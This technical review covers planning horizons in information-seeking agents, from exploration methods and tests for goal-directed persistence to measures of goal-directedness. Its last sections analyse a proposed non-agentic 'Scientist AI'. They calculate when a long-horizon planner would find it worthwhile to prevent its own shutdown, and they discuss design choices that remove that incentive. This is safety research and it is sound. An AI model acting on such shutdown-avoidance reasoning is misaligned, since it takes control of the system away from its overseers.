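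Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues (2023), in *Sophisticated Learning*, tested simulated belief updates in a foraging task. An agent on a 10-by-10 grid dies if it goes too long without food, water or sleep. The locations of these resources depend on a hidden season, which has a 5 percent chance of changing at each step. One square, the hill, reveals the season but not the locations, which the agent must learn over many lives. The baseline method, Sophisticated Inference, searches nine steps ahead and updates its belief about the season along every simulated branch, but keeps its beliefs about the locations fixed. Sophisticated Learning updates both. The table gives average survival, out of a maximum of 100 steps.

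| Method | Updates beliefs about locations while planning | After 20 lives | At life 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated Learning | Yes | 27.4 | 40.8 |
| Sophisticated Inference | No | 24.8 | 37.7 |
| Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning | Yes | 26.2 | 30.3 |
| The same, with a bonus for rarely visited states | Yes | 24.9 | 27.6 |

The paper's main result is that Sophisticated Learning survives 8.2 percent longer than Sophisticated Inference. The figure is correct for life 40 (40.78 steps against 37.68), and with up to 2,000 random seeds, chance is not a plausible explanation. The lead was larger after 20 lives, at 10.6 percent.

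The experiment doesn't show that simulated updates caused the lead, because Sophisticated Learning, unlike the baseline, also revises its beliefs about earlier steps at every simulated step. After finding food at one location, an agent can therefore see a benefit in going to the hill, because learning the season would show when the first location has food. Hodson and colleagues attribute the advantage mainly to this backward reasoning. The Bayes-adaptive agent also simulated belief updates, using the same search, yet by life 40 it was well behind the baseline. It had no separate reward for information and sought information only where this would help it survive. The 8.2 percent lead is therefore the combined benefit of Sophisticated Learning's features, in an environment that the researchers chose to test its expected strengths.

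### Model error far from the data

An exploring planner heads for the places where its model is least reliable, because those places offer the most information. Unlike a planner with a task, it cannot avoid them. The typical symptom is that the planned path reaches a highly informative state in the model, but the real system ends up somewhere else.

To diagnose compounding model error, a builder can withhold some real trajectories from training, give the model their starting states and actions, and record how its error grows with each step. Small differences in the growth rate matter a lot in long rollouts. An error that grows by 10 percent per step is about four times as large after 15 steps and about 117 times after 50.

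Replanning after every real step corrects the starting point of each plan but not the model's later predictions. Shorter rollouts with a value function avoid the least reliable steps. *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems* (Sukhija, Treven and colleagues, 2023) offers another remedy, OPAX, which uses the model's uncertainty when it simulates each step.

Many planners treat the model's average prediction as the truth. OPAX instead lets the planner choose, within limits, what the environment will do. For a state $x$ and action $a$, the model gives a mean prediction $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, and the simulated next state, apart from random noise, is

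$$x'=\mu(x,a)+\beta\,\sigma(x,a)\,\eta$$

where $\beta$ sets the width of the confidence interval and the planner may set each component of $\eta$ anywhere from −1 to 1. The planner looks for the combination of actions and $\eta$ that promises the most information. The system then runs the resulting policy for a whole episode and refits the model. If the promised information is not there, the attempt at least provides data that correct the model. The method adds one imaginary control for every dimension of the state, so a robot task with 58 state dimensions and 4 real controls becomes a planning problem with 62.

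OPAX comes with a convergence guarantee. It assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that with high probability the true dynamics lie within the confidence limits everywhere and in every episode. Sukhija and colleagues show that a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and an uncertainty for every input, meets this condition for a wide class of smooth functions. With normally distributed noise, the largest uncertainty that any policy can expect to meet after $N$ episodes of $T$ steps is then at most of the order of

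$$\beta_N\,T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma_N}{N}}$$

where $\gamma_N$ is the most information that any $N$ episodes could provide. For common types of Gaussian process, the uncertainty converges to zero at every state the system can reach within $T$ steps.

A longer horizon $T$ brings more states within reach, so this guarantee covers more of the environment, but it also raises the bound. If the other terms stayed the same, raising $T$ from 10 to 40 would multiply the bound by eight, and returning it to its original value would take 64 times as many episodes. For a broader class of noise, the bound grows exponentially with $T$, because two trajectories that start close together can separate exponentially. These are upper limits, so actual learning may be much faster.

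OPAX does not correct overcounting, because it calculates the gain at each step from the uncertainty at the start of the episode and then adds up these gains. Sukhija and colleagues prove that this sum is only an upper bound on the true information gain.

OPAX's measured advantage over simpler planners is small. On a simulated pendulum, all the planning methods did well with a Gaussian process, and OPAX ended with slightly lower uncertainty with an ensemble of neural networks. On the robot task with 58 state dimensions, OPAX did at least as well as the best alternatives across three seeds. A builder who already plans with the model's average prediction would mainly gain OPAX's guarantee. A neural ensemble satisfies the guarantee's main assumption only if the ensemble is calibrated.

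### Ensembles that disagree about noise or agree wrongly

An ensemble's reward is too high if it includes noise and too low if all the networks make the same mistake. Repeating one action from the same state distinguishes the two problems. Outcomes that scatter around the prediction indicate noise, while outcomes that cluster somewhere else show that the networks share a mistake.

To address the noise problem, Caron and colleagues recommend networks that each predict a full distribution. The reward can then subtract the noise each network predicts, as in Houlsby and colleagues' formula, even where the noise varies from place to place.

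They tested this reward on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In one version the noise was constant, and in the other it was greater at high speed and near the bottom of the valley. Their planner, PTS-BE, trained its policy on imagined trajectories of 100 steps. The table shows how many of 20 runs reached the goal within 1,000 real steps.

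| Noise | Reward for information gain | Reward for total predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 17 | 10 |
| Varies with speed and position | 18 | 8 |

In theory, the subtraction should matter little under constant noise, and Caron and colleagues attribute the observed difference to errors in the learned noise estimates. The planning horizon also mattered. When the system did not plan and computed the same rewards only after each real step, its average score under constant noise was −1,000, the same as for random action.

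Caron and colleagues tested a standard learner in simulated mazes against versions that added the information reward, planning, or both. Planning for the task reward alone helped little, and in two mazes with a four-legged robot, only the combination reached the goal. A longer lookahead therefore has limited use if the reward being planned for doesn't encourage exploration.

Comparing whole predicted trajectories makes the noise problem worse. Sukhija and colleagues note that the trajectories can separate because of noise or instability even when the model is accurate, so this measure suits only deterministic systems.

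When the ensemble's members agree on a wrong prediction, the error is harder to detect because the planner avoids the places where it occurs, so a test set made up of the planner's own choices will contain few such cases. A builder should hold out some trajectories with random actions and check whether the model's errors on them are as small as the ensemble implies. If the errors are larger, recalibrating the ensemble widens its stated uncertainty. Replacing the ensemble with a Gaussian process may help less than expected. In a simple chain of 50 states, Caron and colleagues found that Gaussian processes explored only marginally better than ensembles.

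In some runs of the foraging task, early misleading observations gave the Sophisticated Learning agent a false belief about where a resource was. The agent based its plans on this belief and died before it could find the correct location. In one season, its model became less accurate over time. More planning does not solve this problem, and Hodson and colleagues say that insufficient planning depth was not the cause. They suggest resetting a belief after repeated mismatches between predictions and observations, but did not test this.

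### A value function that lags behind the reward

An information reward shrinks as the system learns, so a value function trained on earlier rewards can overestimate future reward. The system then keeps returning to places it has already learned. Caron and colleagues prove that, as the information reward fades, the value function for the combined task and information reward converges to the one for the task reward alone. Their proof concerns the exact value function, so a learned estimate can still lag behind it.

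When the reward at a place has just fallen to zero, the true value of staying there is zero, but the learned value is still high. Each update moves the learned value 1 percent of the way toward a target, which is the imagined rewards plus the discounted old estimate at the end of the rollout.

| Discount factor | Rollout length | Updates needed to halve the outdated value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 step | 693 |
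| 0.99 | 1 step | 6,931 |
| 0.99 | 15 steps | 495 |

A longer objective horizon makes the error last longer because the target consists almost entirely of the old estimate. A longer rollout corrects it sooner because 15 imagined rewards of zero carry more weight. Real networks learn less regularly than this, but the same two effects apply.

A builder can test for the lag by comparing the value function's estimate at a state with the discounted sum of rewards from a long rollout that uses the current ensemble. If the estimate is consistently higher, the value function is out of date. The easiest remedy is to recompute the rewards of stored transitions with the current ensemble. If this is not enough, the builder can train the value function more often between model updates, lengthen the rollouts as far as the model allows, or lower the discount factor.

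### Finishing a map by a short path

A planner with no faults in its model, ensemble or value function will still do badly if information gain is the wrong objective for the task. *Information Gain Is Not All You Need* (Ericson, Pedro and Jensfelt, 2025) distinguishes two tasks in robot mapping. Under a limited budget, such as a battery that will run out before the map is complete, the robot should gather as much information as it can. If the robot has to map everything to a given standard, every successful route gathers about as much information as any other, so the best route is the shortest.

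Suppose a robot stands in a corridor with an unmapped closet 2 meters to its left and an unmapped hall 10 meters to its right. The hall holds ten times as much information. Mapping both takes 22 meters of travel if the robot starts with the hall and 14 if it starts with the closet. Without discounting, the two routes score the same because they gather the same total information. With a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.99 per meter, the planner chooses the hall first because that route brings the larger gain sooner, so a longer horizon does not make the planner prefer the shorter route.

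In this failure, the map fills quickly at first, but the robot then drives back and forth to cover small areas it left behind. To check for it, a builder can compare the planner with the nearest-frontier rule, which always sends the robot to the closest boundary between mapped and unmapped space. The comparison should include the distance traveled by the time the map is complete, since the planner may be ahead until late in the run. *Biasing Frontier-Based Exploration with Saliency Areas* (2025) describes how robots that predict the unseen part of the map explore faster early on but have to backtrack at the end.

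Ericson and colleagues varied how much weight a robot gave to information gain relative to distance. The more weight it gave to gain, the longer its path to a complete map, even when the simulation supplied the exact gain at each frontier. No weight did substantially better than zero, at which the robot simply goes to the nearest frontier.

Their remedy uses information gain only to decide which frontiers are worth visiting at all. The robot then chooses the frontier $t$ with the greatest distance advantage,

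$$\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{s'\in R}d(t,s')-d(s,t)$$

where $s$ is its current position, $R$ is the set of places it can reach and $d$ is the distance along the shortest path. A high score means that the frontier is close to the robot but far from most other places, so returning later would be expensive. In the corridor, the average distance from either room to the space between them is 6 meters. The closet scores 6 − 2 = 4 and the hall 6 − 10 = −4, so the robot maps the closet first.

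In simulations of an office, a cave and a maze, this rule produced significantly shorter paths than gain maximization or the nearest-frontier rule. The simulated robots always knew their exact position. A real robot may sometimes have to revisit a familiar place to correct its position estimate, and information gain can help decide when.

In *FrontierNet* (2025), tests on two scenes found that the planner mapped less efficiently when it treated all frontiers as equally informative, because it then favored nearby ones. This seems to contradict the results above, but the tests measured the percentage of the volume mapped as exploration went on, which is closer to the limited-budget task. Two scenes are also too few to show how often estimating gain helps.

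### A procedure for choosing the horizon

If the task is to gather information within a budget, a builder can choose the horizon as follows:

1. Estimate $L$, the number of steps to the next informative region. With a simulator, compute the shortest paths from typical states to states with much higher uncertainty. Without one, run slowly varying random actions and record the number of steps between large gains.
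2. Replay withheld trajectories through the model and find $D$, the rollout length beyond which its predicted gains no longer put the trajectories in the right order.
3. If $D$ is greater than $L$, simulate at least $L+1$ actions. Otherwise, keep rollouts within $D$ steps and use a value function for later gains, or combine several steps into one action.
4. Vary the lookahead depth at a fixed discount factor, then vary the discount factor at a fixed depth. Use several random seeds for each setting.
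5. Stop when the information gathered per real step no longer rises, and choose the shortest horizon that does about as well as the best.

The estimate of $L$ is only a starting point. In Little and Sommer's mazes, ten-step planning worked well even though most rooms were more than ten steps apart.

The best discount factor may lie in the middle of the range. For example, a distant region might yield 1 bit, once, after 50 steps, while a local source yields 0.001 bits per step. A planner with a frozen belief assumes that the local source will never run out.

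| Discount factor | Value of the distant bit | Value of staying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.010 | Stay |
| 0.97 | 0.218 | 0.033 | Leave |
| 0.99 | 0.605 | 0.100 | Leave |
| 0.999 | 0.951 | 1.000 | Stay |

With a discount factor of 0.9, the planner stays because it discounts the distant bit too heavily, but with 0.999 it stays because it counts the local gain about a thousand times. If performance falls at very high discount factors, overcounting is a possible cause, and simulating belief updates may help more than shortening the horizon.

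Published comparisons rarely vary lookahead and the objective horizon separately. The planner of Arbelaiz and colleagues had no value function, so each extra step of lookahead also extended the objective horizon. Hodson and colleagues varied the lookahead from one to nine steps in a version of the foraging task where the agent already knew the environment, and survival kept improving up to nine. From five steps on, a search that reused stored values did worse than a full search because some of those values were inaccurate. However, the full search took about 28 times as much computation at five steps. A builder should use the same search method throughout the sweep and check whether poor results at long lookahead come from the search running out of time.

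The planner's own predicted gain is a poor measure for the last step, because overcounting and model error both inflate it. Arbelaiz and colleagues measured uncertainty over a fixed set of states and inputs, and found that it followed the same trend across horizons as the actual prediction error on that set. On a real system, the builder does not have the true dynamics but can check against the prediction error on withheld trajectories. The builder should average the measure over the whole run, since a greedy planner is often ahead at the start.

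A sweep can also stop too soon. In Hassoon and Dredze's circuits, a planner gained nothing from more lookahead until it could look further ahead than the number of tools it had to build, and then it succeeded every time. Stopping the sweep when performance first failed to improve would have led to choosing one-step selection. The sweep should therefore extend past the estimated $L$, using rollouts or a value function, before a lack of improvement counts as a reason to stop.

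## How to test whether the horizon produces persistence

Researchers who compared horizons usually recorded how much a system learned, or how well it then did a task. To find out why a planner keeps going toward something distant, an experimenter has to vary the objective separately from the horizon and interrupt the system on its way. Two objectives and two horizons make four cells:

| | One-step horizon | Multi-step horizon |
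|---|---|---|
| Information as the objective | Takes the action with the highest immediate information gain | Maximizes the discounted sum of information gains |
| Task reward as the objective | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Maximizes the discounted sum of rewards |

"Horizon" here means the objective horizon. The discount factor sets it, at 0 in the one-step cells and 0.9 in the multi-step cells.

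All four cells can use the corridor with the one-way door and five steps to the cabinet. The information cells keep the probe and the hidden bits. In the reward cells, a lever replaces the probe and gives 0.029 points per pull, and opening the cabinet earns 1 point. These values match those in the information cells, so a difference in behavior can't arise just because the cabinet is more valuable under one objective.

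### Five signs and their controls

*From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, a paper on purposive AI systems, lists two classical criteria for directedness: keeping to a goal under disturbance, and changing actions when necessary. An experimenter can break these down into five signs.

1. *Crossing steps with no gain.* The system leaves the bench and walks the empty corridor.
2. *Resuming after displacement.* The experimenter pushes the system back partway along, and it sets off again.
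3. *Rerouting around a block.* The corridor forks just inside the door into a short branch and a long one. The experimenter closes the short branch while the system is in it, and the system turns back and takes the other.
4. *Taking preparatory actions.* The experimenter locks the cabinet and leaves the key in a side alcove. The system fetches the key, which reveals nothing and pays nothing.
5. *Stopping when the question is answered.* Once the system knows what the cabinet holds, it makes no further effort to look inside.

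Each sign needs a control, because a system can fetch a key even when it has no use for it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate small grids. The model collected the key in every run when a locked door blocked the way to its goal, but it still collected the key in 17 percent of runs when they removed the door. On grids with two equally short paths, it picked up a useless key lying on one of them 67 percent of the time. A fair test should therefore measure how much more often the system takes a preparatory action when it is needed than when it is not.

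Arghal and colleagues also warn that a system may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. Their model chose the right action less often the farther it was from the goal. Before running the corridor test, the experimenter should reward every system for each forward step and check that it can reach the end.

### What each cell should do

As in the original corridor, the one-step cells never leave the bench and the multi-step cells leave at once.

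If the experimenter lets a planner take three of the five steps and then pushes it back two, the cabinet's value from the planner's position falls from 0.81 to 0.66. Waiting would only delay the same payoff, so the planner walks forward again. This does not depend on commitment to its earlier plan, because the planner is solving the same problem from a different place. A 20-step corridor allows a sharper prediction. There, the exact information planner leaves the bench when one answer leads by seven readings. If the experimenter carries it back to the bench, it should leave again without probing, because the lead is still seven.

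A one-step chooser placed inside the corridor is harder to score. Every action there has zero gain, so its behavior depends on how the program breaks ties. If "forward" comes first in its list of actions, it goes straight to the cabinet, as a planner would. If it chooses at random between forward and back, it takes 20 steps on average to get from the door to the far end, while a planner takes four. In the 20-step corridor, the random chooser averages 380 steps and the planner takes 19. If the experimenter records only whether the system arrived, this random walk will look persistent. The experimenter can avoid the problem by giving every system a waiting action and breaking all ties in favor of waiting.

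With that rule, the predictions are as follows.

| Test | Information, one-step | Information, multi-step | Reward, one-step | Reward, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at the bench | Probes forever | Leaves at once | Pulls the lever forever | Leaves at once |
| Pushed back, or placed in the corridor | Waits | Walks to the cabinet | Waits | Walks to the cabinet |
| Short branch closed | Waits | Takes the long branch | Waits | Takes the long branch |
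| Cabinet locked, key in the alcove | Ignores the key | Fetches the key | Ignores the key | Fetches the key |
| At the cabinet, contents known | Waits | Waits | Opens it while it pays | Opens it while it pays |

The first four rows separate the programs by horizon, and the last separates them by objective. If the programs solve the problem exactly, these results follow from how the programs are defined, so running the test only checks the code. The test is informative for trained networks, because a network's behavior may not match the horizon its designers used in training.

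### The case for the horizon

The recursion for planned information gain uses the gain $g$ only as a number to add up, so an experimenter can replace $g$ with points, money or any other payoff without changing how the recursion discounts payoffs or chooses the best next action. Setting the discount factor to zero removes later payoffs of any kind, so a one-step reward-seeker lacks the first four signs for the same reason as a one-step information-seeker. Both show them when the discount factor rises.

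In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) reach a matching result about incentives. They study a training method that optimizes each action for its immediate reward, which they describe as equivalent to a discount factor of zero. They prove that a system optimized this way has an incentive to control its current state and reward but no later ones. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the incentive extends to every later state and reward. The proof depends on which rewards count toward an action, regardless of what those rewards are for.

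The horizon can also change behavior unrelated to persistence. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025), an agent with a limited budget stopped choosing a risky action when its horizon rose from 100 to 200 steps.

A longer horizon does not always add persistence. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one branch gives an immediate reward of 10, and the other gives 0, then 50, then −50. The second branch has a discounted value of $50\gamma-50\gamma^2$, which exceeds 10 only when the discount factor $\gamma$ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Raising $\gamma$ into this range makes the system accept the unrewarded step to reach the 50. Raising it further makes the system choose the immediate 10 again, because the final loss cancels too much of the gain.

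### Systems that only look like planners

A one-step chooser can cross the corridor if it finds a small gain at every step. Suppose each place in the corridor has a sign, and reading it once yields 0.05 bits about something unrelated. The first sign yields more information than a probe, so the chooser steps through the door and follows the signs to the cabinet. The one-step rule traveled back and forth along Sun and colleagues' 50-state corridor in the same way.

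The experimenter can expose the difference by pushing the chooser back two places. The chooser then stands among signs it has already read, and it waits. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, a paper on how goal-directed behavior emerges, contrasts a leaf carried by the wind with a system that reaches the same result from many starting points. The chooser is more like the leaf, because its movement depends on the unread signs near it.

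A learned value function is a more serious difficulty for the four-cell design, because it lets a system pursue a distant outcome while simulating only one step. *Learning to Plan from Random Exploration* (2026) describes a planner that predicts the result of each single action and takes the one that most improves its estimated chance of eventually reaching a goal. An experimenter who sorted systems by lookahead depth would put this planner in a one-step cell, where it would seem to refute the claim that the horizon produces persistence. It belongs in a multi-step cell because its objective extends beyond the next step.

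A rerouting test can distinguish a system that follows stored values from one that plans afresh. Suppose the stored values rise along the short branch toward the cabinet, and the experimenter blocks that branch at its midpoint. A system that follows stored values stays at the block, where the value is the highest it can reach, until further training lowers the values there. A planner that simulates the whole route turns back immediately.

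Keeping an old plan also produces persistence. *When to Re-Plan* (2026) describes a reasoning network with a high-level and a low-level part, and a separate setting controls how many steps a subgoal lasts before the network revises it. With a long period, the network stays committed but may pursue a subgoal that no longer fits. In the corridor, a system that runs through the list "five steps forward, then open" crosses the empty stretch without valuing anything at the far end. If it is pushed back two places, it stops two places short of the cabinet and tries to open it from there. A system that holds the direction "forward" for ten steps does better, because it has enough steps left to make up the distance.

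To separate these cases, the experimenter can supplement the earlier tests by telling the system midway what the cabinet holds.

| System | Pushed back two places | Short branch closed | Told the answer midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information planner that replans | Walks on | Takes the long branch | Stops |
| One-step chooser following signs | Stops among the signs it has read | Stops at the block | Follows the remaining signs |
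| One-step simulation with fixed values for each place | Walks on | Stays at the block | Walks on |
| Fixed list of actions | Ends two places short | Keeps pushing at the block | Walks on |
| Direction held for ten steps | Walks on | Keeps pushing at the block | Walks on |

All five systems cross the corridor when nobody interferes, so the first sign alone is poor evidence of foresight.

The reward can also reflect foresight. In the method that Farquhar and colleagues study, an overseer can estimate how useful an action will be later and add that estimate to the immediate reward. If an overseer gives 0.1 points for each step closer to the cabinet along an open route, a one-step reward-seeker leaves the lever, crosses the corridor, resumes after a push and turns back at a block. It shows these signs at a discount factor of zero because the overseer used a long horizon to set the rewards. Farquhar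 and colleagues add that short-sighted training can produce far-reaching behavior without anyone intending it, as when a language model trained to predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time writes coherent paragraphs.

A system can reliably cross a stretch without reward, and find its way again after interruptions, only if something connects its present choice to the distant reward. The planner may make this connection during its search, a value function may have stored it in training, or a person may have built it into the rewards. Cutting one component's horizon to a single step therefore removes persistence only if no other component supplies the connection.

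### What the objective decides

A discount factor of 0.9 won't make a planner persist down a corridor if the cabinet at the end offers it no gain. The horizon allows distant gains to count, but the objective determines which outcomes are gains. Suppose one branch leads to an unknown bit and the other to a point of reward. An information-seeking planner and a reward-seeking planner with the same horizon will take different branches with equal persistence. If the experimenter swaps the contents and tells both planners, each should switch branches.

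The objective also determines whether the pursuit ends, because a planner stops when it has nothing left to gain. Once the information planner has learned a fact for certain, it has no reason to open the cabinet again, because doing so would yield no more information. A reward planner will keep opening a cabinet that refills with a point after each opening, but it will stop if the cabinet gives a point only once. In practice, information does not always run out either. A planner that seeks information about everything can continue as long as its environment contains anything unknown, and Sun and colleagues constructed an endless row of gambling machines where there is always more to learn.

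Noisy measurements make stopping harder to test. Another reading always has some expected gain, so a rule that only maximizes information never stops probing on its own. The planners that Hassoon and Dredze study stop at a confidence target. Hassoon and Dredze record separately whether the answer is correct, because a system with a wrong model can stop with high confidence in a false answer. Testing the fifth sign also requires recording both stopping and correctness, since stopping ends the pursuit even when the answer is wrong.

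### The nearest existing experiment

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, come closest to filling the four cells. They add information gain to the reward with an adjustable weight and maximize the sum over one or more steps. In their diagnosis task, a patient has one of four conditions, and each of two tests reports one binary feature of the condition with 80 percent accuracy. Each test subtracts 1 point, a correct diagnosis adds 10 and a wrong one subtracts 50. The table shows the average number of tests before a diagnosis.

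| Objective | One-step | Three-step |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 2.00 | 5.91 |
| Reward plus information, weight 1 | 2.00 | 9.73 |
| Reward plus information, weight 100 | 13.27 | 13.21 |

The one-step systems here consider one test and the diagnosis that would follow it, which is slightly more than a purely immediate reward.

In the top row, the horizon determines whether the system continues. After one run of each test, the most likely condition has a probability of 64 percent. Repeating a test either confirms the leading answer or produces a tie, and neither result improves the expected diagnosis. The one-step system therefore stops, because a repeat would lose a point for no immediate benefit. A longer lookahead includes the further test that would break a tie, which makes the repeat worthwhile and gives the first sign of persistence, over one step.

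In the bottom row, the number of tests depends on the information weight and hardly at all on the horizon. With a weight of 100, another test earns about 1.25 points when one answer leads by three results and 0.32 when it leads by four. Testing therefore gives a net gain until the lead reaches four, so a one-step chooser keeps testing until then. The 13 tests look like persistence, but each one brings a small immediate gain, like the signs in the corridor.

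Cooper and Velasquez also varied the discount factor with the lookahead fixed at three steps. At a weight of 1, the system ran 9.88 tests with a discount factor of 0.99 and 5.82 with 0.9. The reward-only planner ran between 5.77 and 6.04 at every discount factor. They conclude that heavy discounting makes both systems effectively short-sighted. The results of another of their tasks support this, since both systems fell to about two observations, the same as the one-step system, but in the diagnosis task even the most heavily discounted planner ran almost three times as many tests as the one-step system.

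The experiment has no true information-only condition with a short horizon. A multi-step system with no reward for a correct answer scanned a grid 200 times without ever choosing a location, but in two other tasks it chose immediately without observing anything. These results leave it unclear how an information objective alone affects stopping. Cooper and Velasquez also never displaced a system or blocked its route.

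Other evidence is less direct because it measures task scores and learning speed rather than persistence. Plan2Explore did far better than its one-step variant, and planning helped most in Little and Sommer's mazes. But a system can learn quickly without persisting if informative states happen to be nearby or random movement carries it to them. A persistent system can also score badly if its model is wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, draws a related distinction between the length of task an agent can complete and whether its actions stay consistent with one goal.

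Some recent tests address interruption. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades persistence, from abandoning a task immediately, through continuing for two or three steps, to maintaining long-term plans under mild perturbation. A chooser following a trail would earn the grades that count steps, but the grade that requires perturbation is closer to the displacement test. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a second program displaces agents that operate computers by taking valid but unrelated actions until the screen no longer resembles the one for the original task. To use this method in the four-cell design, an experimenter would also have to train otherwise identical agents with different horizons.

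### Scoring the cells with measures of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that attributing a goal to a system is justified when it helps to predict what the system will do. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, takes four steps to compute:

1. Choose a utility function, such as 1 if the cabinet has been opened and 0 otherwise.
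2. For each average utility that a policy could achieve, find the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible.
3. Among these policies, find the one that best predicts the system's actual choices.
4. Subtract the predictive score of uniform random guessing, with both scores measured as log probabilities.

A mouse that can go left or right scores 0.69 nats with respect to getting the cheese if it always moves toward it, and 0.19 nats if it does so 80 percent of the time.

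In the corridor, suppose each system makes six decisions with two options each, so that only an unbroken walk opens the cabinet in time. With respect to opening the cabinet, the planner's goal-directedness score is $6\ln 2$, or 4.16 nats, and the one-step chooser at the bench scores 0.016. With respect to the number of probes, which each of its actions increases immediately, the one-step chooser also scores 4.16. A high score is therefore evidence of persistence only if the experimenter chooses a distant outcome and makes sure that no series of immediate gains leads to it.

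MacDermott and colleagues proved a theorem that shows why the choice of outcome matters. If a system's decisions can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system is at least as goal-directed toward the earlier outcome as toward the later one. In their example, a system directed toward next week must also be directed toward tomorrow. The planner's first five decisions affect the cabinet only by bringing the planner to the far end, so it scores at least as high for reaching the far end as for opening the cabinet. We therefore can't tell from the score for reaching the far end which of the two outcomes the planner was pursuing.

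The measure also covers only the situations the experimenter observed. A one-step chooser that breaks ties in favor of "forward" gets the same score as a planner when both start inside the corridor. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest studying behavior under interventions. For the four cells, that means computing a separate score after each push, block and revealed answer.

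Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure is objective. In one of their examples, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. Every path is equally good, so a searching mouse looks the same as a wandering one. The one-step chooser in the empty corridor is a similar case, because an observer cannot judge its steps against its objective. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend observing features such as persistence in simulations, without first assigning the system a goal. An experimenter can record the first four signs this way, but must specify a question to record the fifth.

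Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. To test this by intervention, the experimenter changes how part of the environment works, makes sure the system can learn of the change, and checks whether its policy changes.

Systems in all four cells can pass this test, because even a one-step chooser stops using the probe or the lever if it stops working. The systems differ in which changes they respond to. If the experimenter empties the cabinet and tells the systems, the multi-step ones stay at the bench and the one-step ones behave as before. An experimenter could estimate a system's effective horizon by changing payoffs at increasing distances and finding the farthest change that alters its first action. The same method would also identify the chooser that follows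 signs, because emptying the cabinet does not affect its route.

For trained systems, the result depends on what the experimenter counts as the system. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat does not adapt if its heater starts cooling the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known this would happen. Likewise, a frozen policy, one that no longer learns, usually keeps acting as before when the effects of its actions change, while retraining would produce a new policy. By their definition, the training process and the policy together form an agent, but the frozen policy alone generally does not. It can still cross the corridor and resume after a push, so a system can show several signs of persistence without being an agent in this sense.

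## Whether a short horizon keeps a scientific AI from acting like an agent

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. A world model would generate theories that could explain the data and assign each a probability, and an inference machine would use them to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to it). Their design aims to eliminate goal-directedness and limits the system's actions to computing probabilities. The system keeps no memory between questions, so two identical queries get the same answer.

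### How the Scientist AI would choose experiments

The system would propose experiments likely to reduce its uncertainty about the theories. People would perform or simulate them and add the results to the data. Because there are too many possible experiments to list, Bengio and colleagues suggest training a generator, a network that samples experiments and favors those with higher expected information gain. They would train it with the methods of GFlowNets, networks that learn to sample objects with probability proportional to a reward. For the three coins with gains of 0.193, 0.137 and 0 nats, a generator that sampled in exact proportion to gain would propose the unflipped coin a little under 60 percent of the time, the coin flipped once a little over 40 percent, and the fair coin never.

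A second network would estimate the information gain, so that the generator's training does not require a full calculation for every candidate. Its training examples come from simulation:

1. Sample a candidate experiment from an exploratory version of the generator.
2. Sample a relevant theory from the current distribution over theories.
3. Sample an outcome of the experiment, assuming that the theory is true.

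The program then divides the outcome's probability under that theory by its average probability over all theories, and uses the logarithm of the ratio as the target. Before the first flip of the coin, for example, the sampled theory might be that heads has a 90 percent chance. The target is then ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59, if the coin lands heads and ln(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, if it lands tails. Over many sampled theories and outcomes, the targets average 0.193 nats, which is the expected gain from the first flip.

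The score covers only the next experiment, so this is a randomized form of one-step selection. The generator is the part of the design closest to an agent, because Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another, and the generator favors informative experiments over uninformative ones. But it does not carry out the experiments, and the design uses the Scientist AI a second time to screen them for danger.

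### What a longer horizon would add

If designers scored whole series of experiments, the system would have reasons to protect its ability to do later ones. Staying in operation, keeping access to a laboratory and acquiring instruments would all prepare for those experiments, like picking up the key to the box of coins.

Consider a system that gains the same amount from every experiment and faces a probability $p$ that somebody will shut it down for good after the current step. It can run an experiment now, or use the step to prevent the shutdown and learn nothing. Prevention delays the later gains by one step, while ignoring the risk may lose them all. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, prevention is worth more when

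$$p>\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}$$

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown above which prevention is worth a step |
|---|---|
| 0 or 0.5 | Never worth it |
| 0.9 | 11 percent |
| 0.99 | 1 percent |
| 0.999 | 0.1 percent |

The size of the gain cancels out, so the planner has the same reason whether a source yields modest or large amounts of information. Diminishing returns change little. If each experiment yields 10 percent less than the one before, the thresholds rise by only a ninth, because the planner can still run the postponed experiment later.

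The calculation assumes that the system can prevent the shutdown and that its model represents the possibility. Bengio and colleagues would remove the second condition. They suggest leaving the AI out of its own queries, or asking it to reason about a hypothetical world it does not affect. For experiment design, they would treat the AI's computations as external to that world, so that it does not plan to tamper with its sources of information. Such a planner would assign no value to preventing its own shutdown at any discount factor, because nothing in its model could shut it down. It would still value instruments and laboratory access, which remain in the modeled world.

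### Agents that seek only knowledge

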